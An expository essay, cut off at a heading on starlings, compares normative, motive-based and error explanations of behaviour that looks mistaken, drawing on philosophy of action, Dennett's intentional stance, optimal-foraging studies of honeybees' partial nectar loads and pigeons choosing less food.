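# Explaining behaviour that looks like a mistake: what the agent ought to do, or the motive it had

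## Two ways to explain an act that looks wrong

Anyone who studies the behaviour of animals, people or machines eventually has to explain an act that looks like a mistake. Suppose a crow finds two walnuts on a path and flies off with the smaller one. One observer says the crow did what it ought to do, because the larger nut has a thick shell that takes minutes to crack and the smaller one gives more food per minute. Another says the crow wanted a meal and thought the larger nut was rotten, which explains the choice even if the crow was wrong about the nut. A third thinks the crow had no reason for its choice and just snatches at whatever lies to its left, a habit that today made it miss the better nut.

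The first observer has given a *normative explanation*, which shows that the act is what the agent ought to do in its situation, judged by a standard that she can state without mentioning the agent's beliefs and desires. Her standard was food per minute, and the "ought" is not a moral one. The second has given a *rationalizing explanation*, which cites the agent's motive, meaning a desire and a belief that make the act intelligible even if it was wrong. (Philosophers do not use "rationalizing" in its everyday sense of making excuses.) The third has given an *error explanation*, which traces the act to a failure of perception, reasoning, control or design and names no goal that the act served.

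Normative and rationalizing explanations are easy to confuse because both are often true of the same act. A crow that ought to take the small nut may also want food and see that the small nut will open quickly. The two explanations differ when the agent is wrong about its situation, or when it does the right thing for an unrelated motive. Errors can also occur at more than one point. If the crow mistook a sound nut for a rotten one, its perception was at fault, but its choice still served a goal. The perceptual error explains the crow's belief, which in turn explains its choice.

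### Why the chicken crossed the road

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, the developmental psychologists Csibra and Gergely (1998) use an old joke to distinguish the first two kinds of explanation. Asked why the chicken crossed the road, we can answer that it crossed to get to the other side, or that it wanted to be on the other side. Anyone who accepts one answer will probably accept the other. Csibra and Gergely call the first answer teleological, meaning that it explains the act by an end or purpose, here a state of the world that comes after the act. It is a good answer if crossing is a sensible way to reach the far side, given the road as it is, and it involves no claim about the chicken's mind. They call the second answer mentalistic, and it refers to a state of the chicken that comes before the act.

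The teleological answer comes close to a normative explanation, but it is incomplete. It shows that the chicken ought to cross if it ought to be on the far side, but it doesn't show whether the chicken ought to be there. A biologist might settle that by pointing to the food on that side.

Csibra and Gergely think that infants start with teleological explanations and come to mentalistic ones later. The experiment behind this claim, which they ran with two colleagues, showed infants an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. In some trials the small circle went straight to the large one, a path the infants had never seen it take, and in others it jumped as before, though nothing was in the way. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the familiar jump, which psychologists read as a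 sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have noticed that the jump now looked wrong.

Csibra and Gergely explain the result by crediting infants with a *principle of rational action*, which says that a goal explains an act if and only if the act looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the actual situation. With the rectangle in place, the jump is the shortest path. Without it, the circle ought to go straight. An adult would say that the circle wants to reach the other one and thinks the rectangle is solid, but the infant needs to consider only the rectangle and the goal. Csibra and Gergely concede that their data cannot rule out the possibility that infants ascribe a desire to the circle. They base their case on the later appearance of signs of mentalistic understanding and on a prediction, untested when they wrote, that autistic children, who have trouble with tasks about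 other people's beliefs, would pass this task.

Csibra and Gergely also argue, more usefully for explaining odd behaviour, that the mentalistic answer depends on the teleological one. To work out what the chicken wanted, an observer first looks for an outcome that would make crossing the road sensible. She then assumes that the chicken desired that outcome and believed the relevant facts about the road. This second step adds little when the chicken's beliefs are true. But if the chicken crosses to reach a heap of grain that turns out to be gravel, nothing on the far side justifies the trip, and the teleological answer fails. The observer can still treat the act as rational by imagining a fictional world where the grain exists and assuming that the chicken believes it is in that world. Csibra and Gergely compare this to the invention of imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take the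 square root of any real number but aren't needed for ordinary sums.

Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* describes a similar scheme from Josef Perner, Johannes Roessler and their colleagues, in which children begin with "pure teleology" and adults arrive at "teleology-in-perspective", which takes account of the agent's view of the facts. *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, also from Cognition and Culture, raises a difficulty for this scheme. Toddlers will correct an adult who has gone to an empty box by mistake, and it is hard to see how they could recognize the box as the wrong one without some grasp of what the adult falsely believes. If that is right, children take the mentalistic step earlier than these psychologists suppose, though the two answers about the chicken would still differ.

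### Reasons that favour an act and reasons that move the agent

Philosophers of action draw much the same distinction between kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a normative reason as a consideration that favours an act, and a motivating reason as one for which the agent acts. For example, a Chancellor (the British finance minister) might introduce a tax on sugary drinks that will reduce child obesity. That effect is a reason in favour of the tax and may also be her reason for introducing it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The policy would be just as good, but anyone who inferred her motive from its merits would be wrong.

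Othello is the opposite case. He kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. She has not, and infidelity would hardly justify murder anyway, so he has no good reason to kill her, yet audiences understand why he does it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a man called Galahad, whose pointless project rests on false beliefs and "crazy desires". An observer can list all his reasons without finding one that justifies what he does, so a rationalizing explanation does not imply that the agent acted well.

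In 1963 Donald Davidson published the best-known account of how a motive explains an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he explained an act by the agent's "primary reason", a belief paired with a desire or some other favourable attitude, and called this kind of explanation a "rationalization". For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. Flipping the switch also alerts a prowler she does not know about, but her primary reason does not explain her act when it is described as alerting the prowler. An observer therefore has to decide which description of an act to explain. An animal cannot correct the observer, who may choose a description that has nothing to do with what the animal wanted.

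Davidson also claimed that the primary reason *causes* the act. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, denied this. They held that giving someone's reason means fitting the act into a larger pattern of sensible behaviour, which is different from finding a cause. Davidson replied that people can have several reasons for an act and do it for only one of them. Someone who vacuums early in the morning may know that she will have no time later, and also that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Both reasons fit the pattern, so if she acted on only one, the only thing that can distinguish it from the other is that it caused her to vacuum. The argument also matters outside philosophy, because an ingenious observer can always think of a belief and a desire that would make sense of an act, but the explanation is true only if that belief and desire caused it.

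Many philosophers now reject one part of this picture, the idea that a motivating reason is a mental state. When Othello deliberates, he thinks about Desdemona, not about his own beliefs. Jonathan Dancy adds that people must be able to act for good reasons, and that good reasons are facts about the world, so nobody could act for one if all motives were states of mind. The encyclopedia entry leans towards this view and calls Desdemona's supposed infidelity what motivated Othello. But it still explains the killing by the fact that he believed she was unfaithful, which is all a rationalizing explanation needs.

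Philosophers also disagree about which facts bear on what an agent ought to do. Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home and flips a light switch which, by a freak coincidence, sets off a small flash of lightning next door and burns the neighbour. She ought not to have touched the switch given all the facts, but she did nothing wrong given the facts she could have known. Some philosophers count only facts the agent could have known, and others accept two oughts, one for each body of facts. Explanations of behaviour need an ought that the agent could meet, since a crow cannot respond to a difference between nuts that it cannot detect. Normative explanations that use this ought are still not rationalizing ones, because what a crow could find out depends on its senses and surroundings, and it may fail to believe what it could easily have found out.

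### Butterfill's two kinds of act

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that the two explanations suit different acts, rather than both applying to any act. In his example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. This might work because Sarah likes lilies, or because she appreciates flowers of any sort. According to the philosopher Butterfill calls the Mentalist, which of these is Ashwin's reason depends on his state of mind. If he acts on the belief that Sarah likes lilies, then her liking them is his reason. The Teleologist says it depends on the function of the act. On Ruth Millikan's version, very roughly, people have cheered others up with such gifts before, those successes explain why Ashwin does it now, and his reason is whatever had to be true for the earlier gifts to succeed.

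A Teleologist and a Mentalist can always agree about which consideration explains an act. A Teleologist can define the belief that Sarah likes lilies as a state that leads to acts which normally succeed only if she does like them. A Mentalist can instead start with the belief and derive the conditions for success from it. They disagree about whether Ashwin's beliefs determine what he should do, or the reverse.

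Butterfill thinks each is right about some acts. A man sees the last bus about to leave and runs. He has a purpose, and there are good reasons to run, but he may have no idea whether he ran to reach the door in time or in the hope that the driver would see him and wait. Butterfill calls such acts "information-based but unreflective", and thinks infants, dogs and rats are capable of them. On his reading of the experiments, a rat that presses a lever for sugar solution acts for a purpose, though hardly anyone would say it thinks about its reasons. The other kind of act is done for reasons. The agent sees a consideration *as* a reason, and seeing it that way is part of what makes him act.

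To show that the second kind exists, Butterfill describes Tom, who wants to impress his passenger Ayesha and overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving will not impress her. Tom has a purpose, so his overtaking is not just a spasm, and he is not misinformed. He is irrational by his own standards, but the Teleologist cannot say so, because the conditions under which an act normally succeeds always count in its favour.

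The example is weaker than it looks because Butterfill stipulates what Tom knows, whereas Ayesha, in the passenger seat, would have to infer it. She might well decide that Tom half expected it to work, or that he was enjoying himself. Butterfill calls both accounts "rationalising" because both show why the agent should act. In Davidson's narrower sense, only the Mentalist's account is rationalising. The Teleologist's account is closer to a normative explanation, though it does refer to one part of the agent's mind, the purpose.

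### Dennett's three stances

Most people share Ayesha's habit of looking for a better belief or a different desire before she calls Tom irrational, and Daniel Dennett built a theory on it. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers a person who wants to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. She could start from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature and trace the effects of each input through the circuits. Dennett calls this the *physical stance*. Nobody could follow a chess program this way in practice, but it is the right stance for predicting breakdowns, such as that a computer won't respond to typing because it is not plugged in. She could instead start from the program and assume that every part works. This is the *design stance*, which people also take when they expect a match to light as they strike it, and its predictions fail when a part fails.

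The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for either approach. The remaining option was to work out the best move, given the rules and aims of chess, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, from the philosophers' word for states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. Taking this stance means assuming that the machine works as its designers planned and that they planned it well.

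*Some Thoughts on Dennett*, a set of lecture notes, breaks the stance into steps. The observer first ascribes to the system the beliefs it ought to have, then the desires it ought to have. The observer then works out the most reasonable act for something with those beliefs and desires, and predicts that the system will do it. Dennett's illustration is a mouse that can see a cat at the left mousehole and cheese at the right one. The mouse ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are there, because it can see them. It ought to want food and want to avoid cats, given what mice need to survive. The observer can therefore predict that it will go right, without having studied this mouse or any mouse in a maze.

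Dennett says the prediction has "a normative or logical basis rather than an empirical one". He writes that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. This prediction rests on arithmetic and on the assumption that mathematicians can get the right answer and want to. Yet the observer ends up with a list of beliefs and desires, and she will cite them if someone asks why the mouse went right. The intentional stance therefore contains both kinds of explanation. The observer uses an "ought" to decide which beliefs and desires to ascribe, and these then explain the act in the rationalizing way. Csibra and Gergely's two steps have the same structure.

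The two kinds of explanation differ when the agent has false information. Dennett's stance allows for misinformation, and he notes that people still explain a mouse's behaviour by its beliefs after tricking it into a stupid belief. Such an act is right given the agent's beliefs, even though it is wrong given the facts.

Dennett can ascribe beliefs and desires so easily because he defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can predict by ascribing them, and he declines to say that the chess computer *really* has any. Davidson also required that the belief and desire cause the act. Another difficulty is that people cannot tell from a single act which belief and desire to ascribe. If a man stands under a tree, that is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett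 answers that this circularity goes away in the long run, because people usually have the beliefs and desires they ought to have. That is reasonable about people in general, but it helps much less in explaining one puzzling act.

### The correctness assumption

All of these methods start by assuming that the act is right for some goal, given what the agent could know and do. Someone who makes this "correctness assumption" looks for a goal and circumstances that would make the act right, and is prepared to give up the assumption if the search goes badly.

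It has several relatives, which differ in what they take "right" to mean and why we should expect it. Csibra and Gergely's principle of rational action concerns efficient means to a goal. Dennett assumes rationality and, for living things, justifies this by natural selection, since creatures whose responses did not suit their needs would have left fewer descendants. Ecologists who model how animals forage assume that the animal maximizes some quantity, called the currency, such as energy gained per second, though biologists dispute how far selection supports this optimality assumption. Davidson's principle of charity says that an interpreter must take another person's beliefs to be mostly true and consistent before she can ascribe any to him. He bases this on what describing a mind requires, not on biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him explains that considerations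 of consistency and coherence constrain how we describe a mind at all, but have no such role in describing physical events.

Dennett describes how people retreat from the assumption that someone is rational when he does not act as predicted. They first revise their view of what he knew, supposing that he didn't hear or doesn't speak English. Next they revise their view of how much he cares about one goal relative to another. They question his rationality last. If their predictions keep failing, they drop the intentional stance and predict his behaviour from the design stance, like an asylum attendant who has learned that a patient will do the reverse of whatever he is told.

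The obvious danger is that nobody ever has to reach the last step. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected, on Dennett's account, that talk of beliefs and desires fits any data too easily, as when the doctor in Molière explains a sleeping powder by its power to cause sleep. Dennett partly agrees. He thinks an explanation that takes rationality for granted is incomplete until theorists show what design produces the rational behaviour. In the meantime the predictions can at least fail, as the one about the mathematicians could. But Dennett offers no rule for how many failures are too many, and he argues against building an allowance for error into the standard, because without a fixed standard nobody could call anything an error. If the players in some town make three illegal moves a game without noticing, they are playing chess badly, not playing a different kind of chess in which three illegal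 moves are legal.

### What each explanation predicts

The way to keep the correctness assumption honest is to change something and see whether the act changes with it.

If the normative explanation of an act is correct, the act should change when the facts that make it right change. If the crow finds out that a large nut has a thin shell, it should take the large one. In a similar case from Dennett, a trainer teaches a mouse to walk exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food, then moves the bar an inch further away. Almost everyone would expect the mouse to take a fifth step instead of jabbing at the air after four, because it now needs the fifth to get the food.

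If the rationalizing explanation is correct, the act should change with what the agent believes or wants, even when the facts of the situation stay the same. If someone stains a sound nut so that it looks rotten, a crow that avoids rot should leave it, although the kernel is as good as before. A crow that has just eaten its fill may leave both stained and unstained nuts. Dennett's example is a man who has learned, for a reward, to press the button under the longer of two pictures. He is then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two lines make one look longer than it is. If actual length governed his choice, the illusion would not affect it, but Dennett expects him to press the button under the line that *looks* longer. Dennett cites no experiment for this, though the illusion is so familiar that he hardly needs one. Csibra and Gergely add a practical difference.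 An observer who considers only the facts can change what someone does only by changing the facts, for instance by blocking the way. An observer who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can also inform, promise or plead.

If the error explanation is correct, the act should either persist through both sorts of change or vary with no pattern that a goal would explain. The crow that snatches to its left will keep doing so when the better nut is on its right, whether that nut's shell is thick or thin and whether or not it looks rotten. A crow whose beak slipped will sometimes take one nut and sometimes the other, with no such pattern.

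The facts and the agent's beliefs tend to change together, since an animal that can respond to a thin shell has usually noticed it. To separate them, an experimenter has to change how things look without changing how they are, or change how they are where the agent cannot tell. Persistent behaviour can also mislead. Dennett mentions the duckling that follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching. This is usually its mother, whom it ought to follow. If it is a person, the duckling keeps following the person, and a test that week would suggest plain error. The normative explanation is correct for the rule, though not for this duckling's use of it, and only someone who knows where ducklings usually hatch could tell the two apart.

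## A honeybee that flies home half full

A honeybee carries nectar to the hive in her crop, a pouch that holds about 60 microlitres. She often flies home with the crop partly empty, although the flowers she is leaving still have nectar. This looks like a mistake, because she will soon have to fly back for nectar she could have taken the first time. Ecologists already knew that an animal can have good reason to carry home a partial load, because food may get harder to find the longer the animal stays in one place. But bees also leave early even when the nectar does not run out.

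Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, set up a feeding site of this kind 30 metres from a hive. It had three artificial flowers, each with one microlitre of sugar solution, which the experimenters refilled after every visit. A bee needed about 55 visits to fill its crop. Between visits, a sliding cover kept the next flower closed, and the bee waited in the air. The average wait ranged from about 4 seconds for one bee to 50 seconds for another, with short waits imitating dense flowers and long waits imitating sparse ones. The experimenters watched twelve marked bees for eight trips each and analysed each bee's last four trips.

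Whether these bees left too early depends on which currency their foraging ought to maximize. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues compared two, rate and efficiency. Suppose a bee collects nectar containing energy *G* and spends energy *C* on a whole trip of duration *T*, including her time in the hive. Rate is her net energy per second, (*G* − *C*)/*T*, and efficiency is her net energy per unit of energy spent, (*G* − *C*)/*C*.

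Under both currencies, the weight of the nectar can make a partial load the best one. A flying bee uses roughly 1% more energy for each milligram she carries, and she carries the nectar from the first flower on every later flight. If each flower adds a weight *w*, her loads on the flights between *N* flowers are *w*, 2*w*, and so on up to (*N* − 1)*w*, which add up to *wN*(*N* − 1)/2. The extra energy she spends carrying nectar therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of flowers, while the amount of nectar grows only in proportion to the number of flowers.

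### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a bee's crop holds the nectar of 30 flowers. On a trip to *n* flowers, she gains 10*n* units of energy, uses 10 + *n* + 0.1*n*² units, and takes 100 + 10*n* seconds. These invented numbers give the following results.

| Flowers | Energy gained | Energy spent | Net gain | Seconds | Net gain per second | Net gain per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
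| 10 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 200 | 0.350 | 2.33 |
| 23 | 230 | 85.9 | 144.1 | 330 | 0.437 | 1.68 |
| 30 | 300 | 130 | 170 | 400 | 0.425 | 1.31 |

The net gain is 9*n* − 10 − 0.1*n*². Dividing this by the time and setting the derivative to zero gives *n*² + 20*n* − 1000 = 0, so the rate peaks at about 23 flowers. Efficiency peaks at 10 flowers, where the cost per flower, 10/*n* + 1 + 0.1*n*, is lowest.

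Suppose a bee has visited 10 flowers and could visit an eleventh. It would bring her 10 units of energy but require her to use an extra 3.1, a net gain of 6.9 in ten seconds. That is 0.69 per second, about twice her average for the trip so far, so she should stay if she ought to maximize her rate of gain. But her net gain per unit of energy used would be about 2.23, slightly below her average of 2.33. If she ought to maximize efficiency, she should go home, even though the eleventh flower would still give her a net gain.

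The right currency depends on what limits the bee. If she can forage for 20,000 seconds in her life, leaving after 10 flowers brings the hive 7,000 units and leaving after 23 brings it about 8,700, so leaving early is a mistake. If instead her flight muscles fail after she has used 3,000 units of energy, leaving after 10 flowers still gives her 100 trips and 7,000 units, but leaving after 23 gives her only about 35 trips and 5,000 units, so leaving early is correct.

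### What the bees did

Schmid-Hempel and colleagues calculated that a bee who waited 20 seconds between real visits should visit 55 flowers, filling her crop, if she was maximizing her rate, but only 19 if she was maximizing efficiency. The bees' loads were much closer to the efficiency predictions. The experimenters also made a separate prediction for each bee from her own travel, feeding and hive times. The rate model's predictions differed significantly from what the bees did (*t* = 8.54, *P* < 0.001), while the efficiency model's did not (*t* = 0.43).

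The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the test compared only averages, in which errors at the two ends largely cancel. The line that best fits the data gives about 15 flowers where the efficiency model predicts 10, and about 35 where it predicts 40. So the bees changed their loads in the right direction, but by less than the model predicts. Still, the efficiency model held up better than the rate model when the experimenters doubled or halved the assumed energy use. Leaving out the time in the hive, about four minutes per trip, brought the rate model closer to the data, but the efficiency model still fitted significantly better.

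The results also count against the idea that the bees were simply making a mistake. If they had left at random, or out of habit after a fixed number of flowers, their loads would not have shrunk as the flights between flowers got longer.

The second bee in the invented example illustrates why Schmid-Hempel and colleagues thought bees ought to maximize efficiency. Earlier work by A. Neukirch had suggested that a worker can do only a limited amount of flying before her flight metabolism deteriorates and she can no longer forage. Sugar can replace the energy she burns but cannot restore her flight metabolism. If the hive can raise only so many workers in a season, it will store more food when each worker gets as much as possible out of her limited flying.

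### Information, carrying costs and short lives

Josué Núñez, who had studied partial loads before them, suggested that it may benefit a bee to come home early because bees pass on news of other food sources in the hive, and she misses it if she stays away too long. This explanation is also normative, but the benefit is information rather than energy. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues did not test it because they wanted to see how much they could explain with energy alone.

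They then tried their model on Núñez's data. Núñez had placed his feeder at distances from 100 to 2,000 metres and found that bees took larger loads when the nectar flowed faster and when the trip was longer. In *Central-place foraging in honey bees* (1986), Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel showed that both currencies predict this pattern, so the pattern alone cannot decide between them. They therefore treated the energy used to carry nectar as unknown, calculated the values at which each currency would match the actual loads, and compared these with physiologists' measurements. The value was impossibly high for the rate model but plausible for the efficiency model. The efficiency model also predicted that, at intermediate flows, bees would fill their crops at distances slightly above 1,000 metres, and Núñez's bees had increased their loads up to 1,000 metres but not beyond. At fast flows,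 however, the model predicted full crops at every distance, whereas the bees did not fill theirs at 600 metres or below.

A more serious problem concerns the energy bees use to carry nectar. Moffatt's *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports measurements on free-flying bees at an automatic feeder. Each time Moffatt doubled the flow of sugar solution, the bees' metabolic rate rose by about 18% and their final load by about 25%. The heavier load does not seem to explain the higher metabolic rate, because bees with the same weight in their crops also burned more energy when the reward was richer, and at low flows their metabolic rate stayed constant during the visit. Moffatt concludes that a motivational drive that depends on the quality of the food source determines how much energy bees use in foraging. He thinks the efficiency hypothesis "loses support" and prefers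 Núñez's idea that bees come home to exchange information.

If Moffatt is right, the argument for partial loads fails under both currencies. In the invented example, dropping the term 0.1*n*² makes the rate and efficiency rise with every flower, so the bee should always fill her crop. The 1985 experiment would then have found the better of two wrong models. Gluing a small weight to a bee's back would help decide between the energy explanation and Núñez's. The energy explanation predicts that she will leave with less nectar. Under Núñez's explanation, the weight should affect her load only if it changes how long she is away or what she can learn at home.

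The evidence for a limited flight budget is also mixed. According to Scientific Beekeeping's *Understanding Colony Buildup and Decline*, a study by Schmid-Hempel found that bees that worked harder died sooner, but that restricting foragers' flight did not extend their average life beyond 40 days. Dukas and Dukas (2011), in *Coping with nonrepairable body damage*, cut about a fifth off the front wings of 21 honeybees and handled 21 others without cutting their wings. The trimmed bees then lived an average of 3.7 days, and the others 4.8. Dukas and Dukas think predators caused most of the difference, because foragers at their site usually died long before old age could weaken them. A bee facing that danger has a reason to spend less time in the air, but saving energy helps her only to the extent that it reduces her flying time.

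### Why the bee need not want anything

Biologists can settle these disputes about the demands of flight, predators and the value of information without finding out what a bee believes or wants. If a bee ought to leave early, it is because a colony whose workers do so will raise more offspring, and this would be true even if bees had no minds. The bee does not have to calculate anything. Higginson and Gilbert (2004), in *Paying for nectar with wingbeats*, say that animals probably cannot track how fast they gain or use energy, and assume that evolution has given them "rules of thumb" that lead to roughly the same behaviour.

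In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) notes that evolutionary biologists often treat the function of a behaviour as if it were the animal's goal. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say they do this because they want the queen's offspring to be raised instead. Okasha takes this as a metaphor for an explanation by natural selection. He thinks the bee "does not really want anything" and is only following hormonal impulses. Researchers who study animal minds instead use "goal" to mean something that the animal represents and that helps cause its behaviour.

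A goal used to judge what an animal ought to do is no evidence that the animal has that goal as a motive, even when its behaviour looks clever. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which take long detours to reach their prey and even lose sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule, based on whether it can see horizontal lines. The detour looks planned and may be just what the spider ought to do, but it would be wrong to explain it by a plan.

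Okasha offers little support for his claim that bees want nothing, citing mainly their simple nervous systems and rigid behaviour. A normative explanation of the half-full crop does not depend on that claim. If researchers found that a bee does represent the hive's need for food, they could add a rationalizing explanation, and the calculation of what she ought to do would stay the same. Moffatt's motivational drive is also part of what motivates the bee. It is a problem for the normative explanation only because it changes the estimate of her costs.

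An animal can be said to have an evolutionary goal only if it has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, which means that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, usually its own survival and reproduction. He gives the example of an ant infected with a liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, but the ant gains nothing, so there is no point in looking for a currency that would make the climb right for the ant.

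A worker bee's foraging serves the colony's reproduction. The currency she is assumed to maximise is only a substitute for that, because reproduction is much harder to measure. Schmid-Hempel, Winston and Ydenberg (1993), in *Foraging of individual workers in relation to colony state*, point out that few studies had investigated how individual workers' behaviour affects the colony's success. They also argue that a worker's effort should depend on the state of her colony, such as its size and food stores. If so, there may be no single currency that is right for all honeybees.

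### Can a biologist always find another currency?

When the rate model failed, biologists could turn to efficiency. If efficiency fails, they can turn to information, and then perhaps to safety from predators. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that those who explain traits as adaptations respond to the failure of one explanation by inventing another, and seldom consider that the trait may not be an adaptation at all. They called this the "Panglossian paradigm", after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believes that everything is for the best. Applied to the bee, the objection is that someone can always find a currency that makes her behaviour right, and that the claim that she is doing what she ought to do is therefore empty.

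Dennett (1983) defended the practice in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*. He saw that the objection also applies to his intentional stance, which assumes rationality much as these biologists assume good design, and he compared the objection to Skinner's complaint about beliefs and desires. He thought Gould and Lewontin had identified pitfalls for careless users of the method but had not shown that the method was unsound.

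People who build optimality models reply more specifically that their experiments test particular models, not the general idea that animals behave optimally. Each model combines a currency with a list of constraints, such as how much a crop holds and how much energy it takes to fly with a load. An experiment can show that this combination is wrong, as the bees' behaviour did for the rate model. Kacelnik and colleagues say that rejecting one model is a clear step forward, but that failing to reject another does not prove it right. A close numerical fit is good evidence for a model, but they did not claim that theirs was the only one that would fit.

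With this reply, the modellers answer the charge that the models are untestable, but they also concede something to Gould and Lewontin. If experiments test only particular currencies and constraints, no single experiment can show that the bee is doing what she ought to do by *some* standard. That she is doing so remains the correctness assumption, and the reply gives a biologist no criterion for when to give it up.

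The philosopher Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, made a related criticism of Dennett. He agreed that it was too early to give up explaining animal behaviour by beliefs and desires. But he thought Dennett had no theory of when such explanations are justified, and had improved only slightly on ethologists' existing guesswork.

Bennett's own theory starts from the idea that an animal has a goal if it does whatever will achieve that goal, provided it has the information that the act will work and is physically able to do it. An observer may explain a class of acts by a goal when they all fit this pattern and no single mechanical rule covers them. If one rule does cover them all, the observer should prefer the rule because it is more basic.

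Suppose a monkey runs up a tree whenever it smells a leopard. Its goal may be to escape from leopards, or the smell may simply trigger the climbing. To find out, Bennett would give the monkey other signs of a leopard, such as a sound, put it where climbing a tree would not help, and allow it some chances to learn. If it still does things that tend to get it away from leopards, the goal explains behaviour that a simple link between the smell and climbing does not.

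Núñez's bees took larger loads both when nectar flowed faster, which raises a bee's overall rate of gain, and when the flight was longer, which lowers it. Kacelnik and colleagues point out that this rules out the simplest mechanical rule, that a bee fills her crop more when food is more plentiful overall. Some other rule may still cover all the cases, such as one that combines the length of the flight out with the speed at which the crop fills. By Bennett's standard, such a rule would remove any reason to say that the bee herself has a goal.

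It would not remove the normative explanation, which explains why bees have that rule and not another. Bennett wanted to know when to credit an animal with a goal that it acts on, which is Okasha's second kind. But Bennett's demand for a criterion applies to the first kind too. Someone who says that evolution designed the bee to be efficient also has to say what would count against that claim.

### What makes a new currency legitimate

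A biologist may change the currency after a failed prediction if she meets two conditions. She needs evidence for the new currency that does not come from the behaviour she is trying to explain. The new currency must also predict something that she did not use to choose it and that the old currency gets wrong. The same conditions apply if she instead changes a constraint, or supposes that the animal's rule evolved in a different environment.

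Efficiency partly meets them. Kacelnik and colleagues admit that they thought of the flight-budget argument after seeing the 1985 results, but Neukirch's evidence for such a budget came from a separate study. The loads in Núñez's experiment were a real test, although the modellers adjusted the energy assumed for carrying nectar to get the best fit. They also cite a finding from the dances bees use to recruit others to a food source. Judging by these dances, energy spent at a source lowers its attractiveness more than an equal amount of energy gained raises it. We would expect this if bees maximise efficiency, but not if they maximise rate. Moffatt's measurements are evidence against the model's account of energy use, and they too are independent of the loads the model was built to explain.

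Higginson and Gilbert describe a case that is harder to judge. Older honeybees have worn wings, and they accept lavender flower heads with fewer open flowers than younger bees do. Energy does not seem to explain this. Experiments on bumblebees had shown that clipping the wings does not increase the energy needed for flight, though it makes the bee beat her wings faster. Higginson and Gilbert therefore proposed a third currency, energy gained per wingbeat, assuming that a bee's flight motor wears out after a fixed number of beats. As her wings deteriorate, she uses up her beats faster, so she should spend less time in the air looking for better flowers.

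The bumblebee experiments give the new currency some independent support, and the model's prediction of how fast bees should become less choosy came close to the field data. But the prediction depends heavily on how dangerous it is to land on a flower. Higginson and Gilbert assumed that a predator kills the bee on 2 visits in 100,000, the lowest value in the range of 2 to 8 estimated by the study they relied on. If the risk is above about 2.5 in 100,000, the model no longer predicts that bees with worn wings become less choosy. The close fit is therefore weak evidence for the currency, especially since Dukas and Dukas found that foragers at their site seldom lived long enough to wear out.

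It would be better to work out the currency from the animal's circumstances and then change the circumstances. *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory* (Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues, 1994) shows how to do this for animals that collect food for others and must also feed themselves. An animal limited by the energy it can spend in a day delivers most by being efficient. If time is the limit, the best behaviour depends on how quickly the animal can replace its energy. One that refuels slowly should still forage almost as efficiently as it can, while one that refuels quickly should behave more as the rate currency predicts. For a starling feeding its young, the calculated best time at a feeding place falls from 170 seconds to 70 as the bird's net refuelling rate rises from 5 watts to 40. An experimenter could change how fast a parent can feed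 itself and see whether its trips change as predicted.

Comparing species is another test. The University of Cambridge's *Getting maximum calories in shortest time is the priority for bumblebees* describes research in which bumblebees chose nectar that gave the greatest immediate return of energy, as the rate currency predicts. It contrasts them with honeybees, whose more energy-efficient foraging should prolong their working lives. To explain the difference by flight budgets, a biologist would have to show that flying wears out a honeybee faster than a bumblebee, or that losing a worker harms a honeybee colony more. Otherwise she has only assigned each species the currency that fits it. The bumblebee evidence so far does not make such a difference easy to show, since Higginson and Gilbert cite an experiment in which bumblebees with clipped wings also died sooner.

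## Pigeons and starlings that choose the option with less food

The psychologist Thomas Zentall and his collaborators devised a task in which pigeons give up more than half the food they could have had. A honeybee that leaves nectar behind saves some energy, but it is hard to see what the pigeons save.

In one version of the task, eight hungry pigeons chose between two white keys. When a pigeon pecked the first key, the key changed colour for ten seconds. On 20% of trials it turned red, for example, and food always followed. On the other 80% it turned green, and food never came. The second key turned blue or yellow for ten seconds, and food followed each colour half the time. The first key therefore led to food less often, but its colour showed at once whether food was coming, while the second key left the pigeon uncertain until the end. By the twelfth session the pigeons were choosing the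 first key 97% of the time.

The preference moved when the experimenters swapped the sides of the box, so a liking for one side cannot explain it. The pigeons could also tell which option gave more food. In a later phase, food followed both colours of the poorer option 20% of the time, so neither colour helped predict whether food would come. The pigeons then chose that option on only 12% of trials. *Pigeons Prefer Discriminative Stimuli Independently of the Overall Probability of Reinforcement* (Stagner, Laude and Zentall, 2012) describes the same preference for an option that gives pigeons 40% as much food as the other.

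### The same task with starlings

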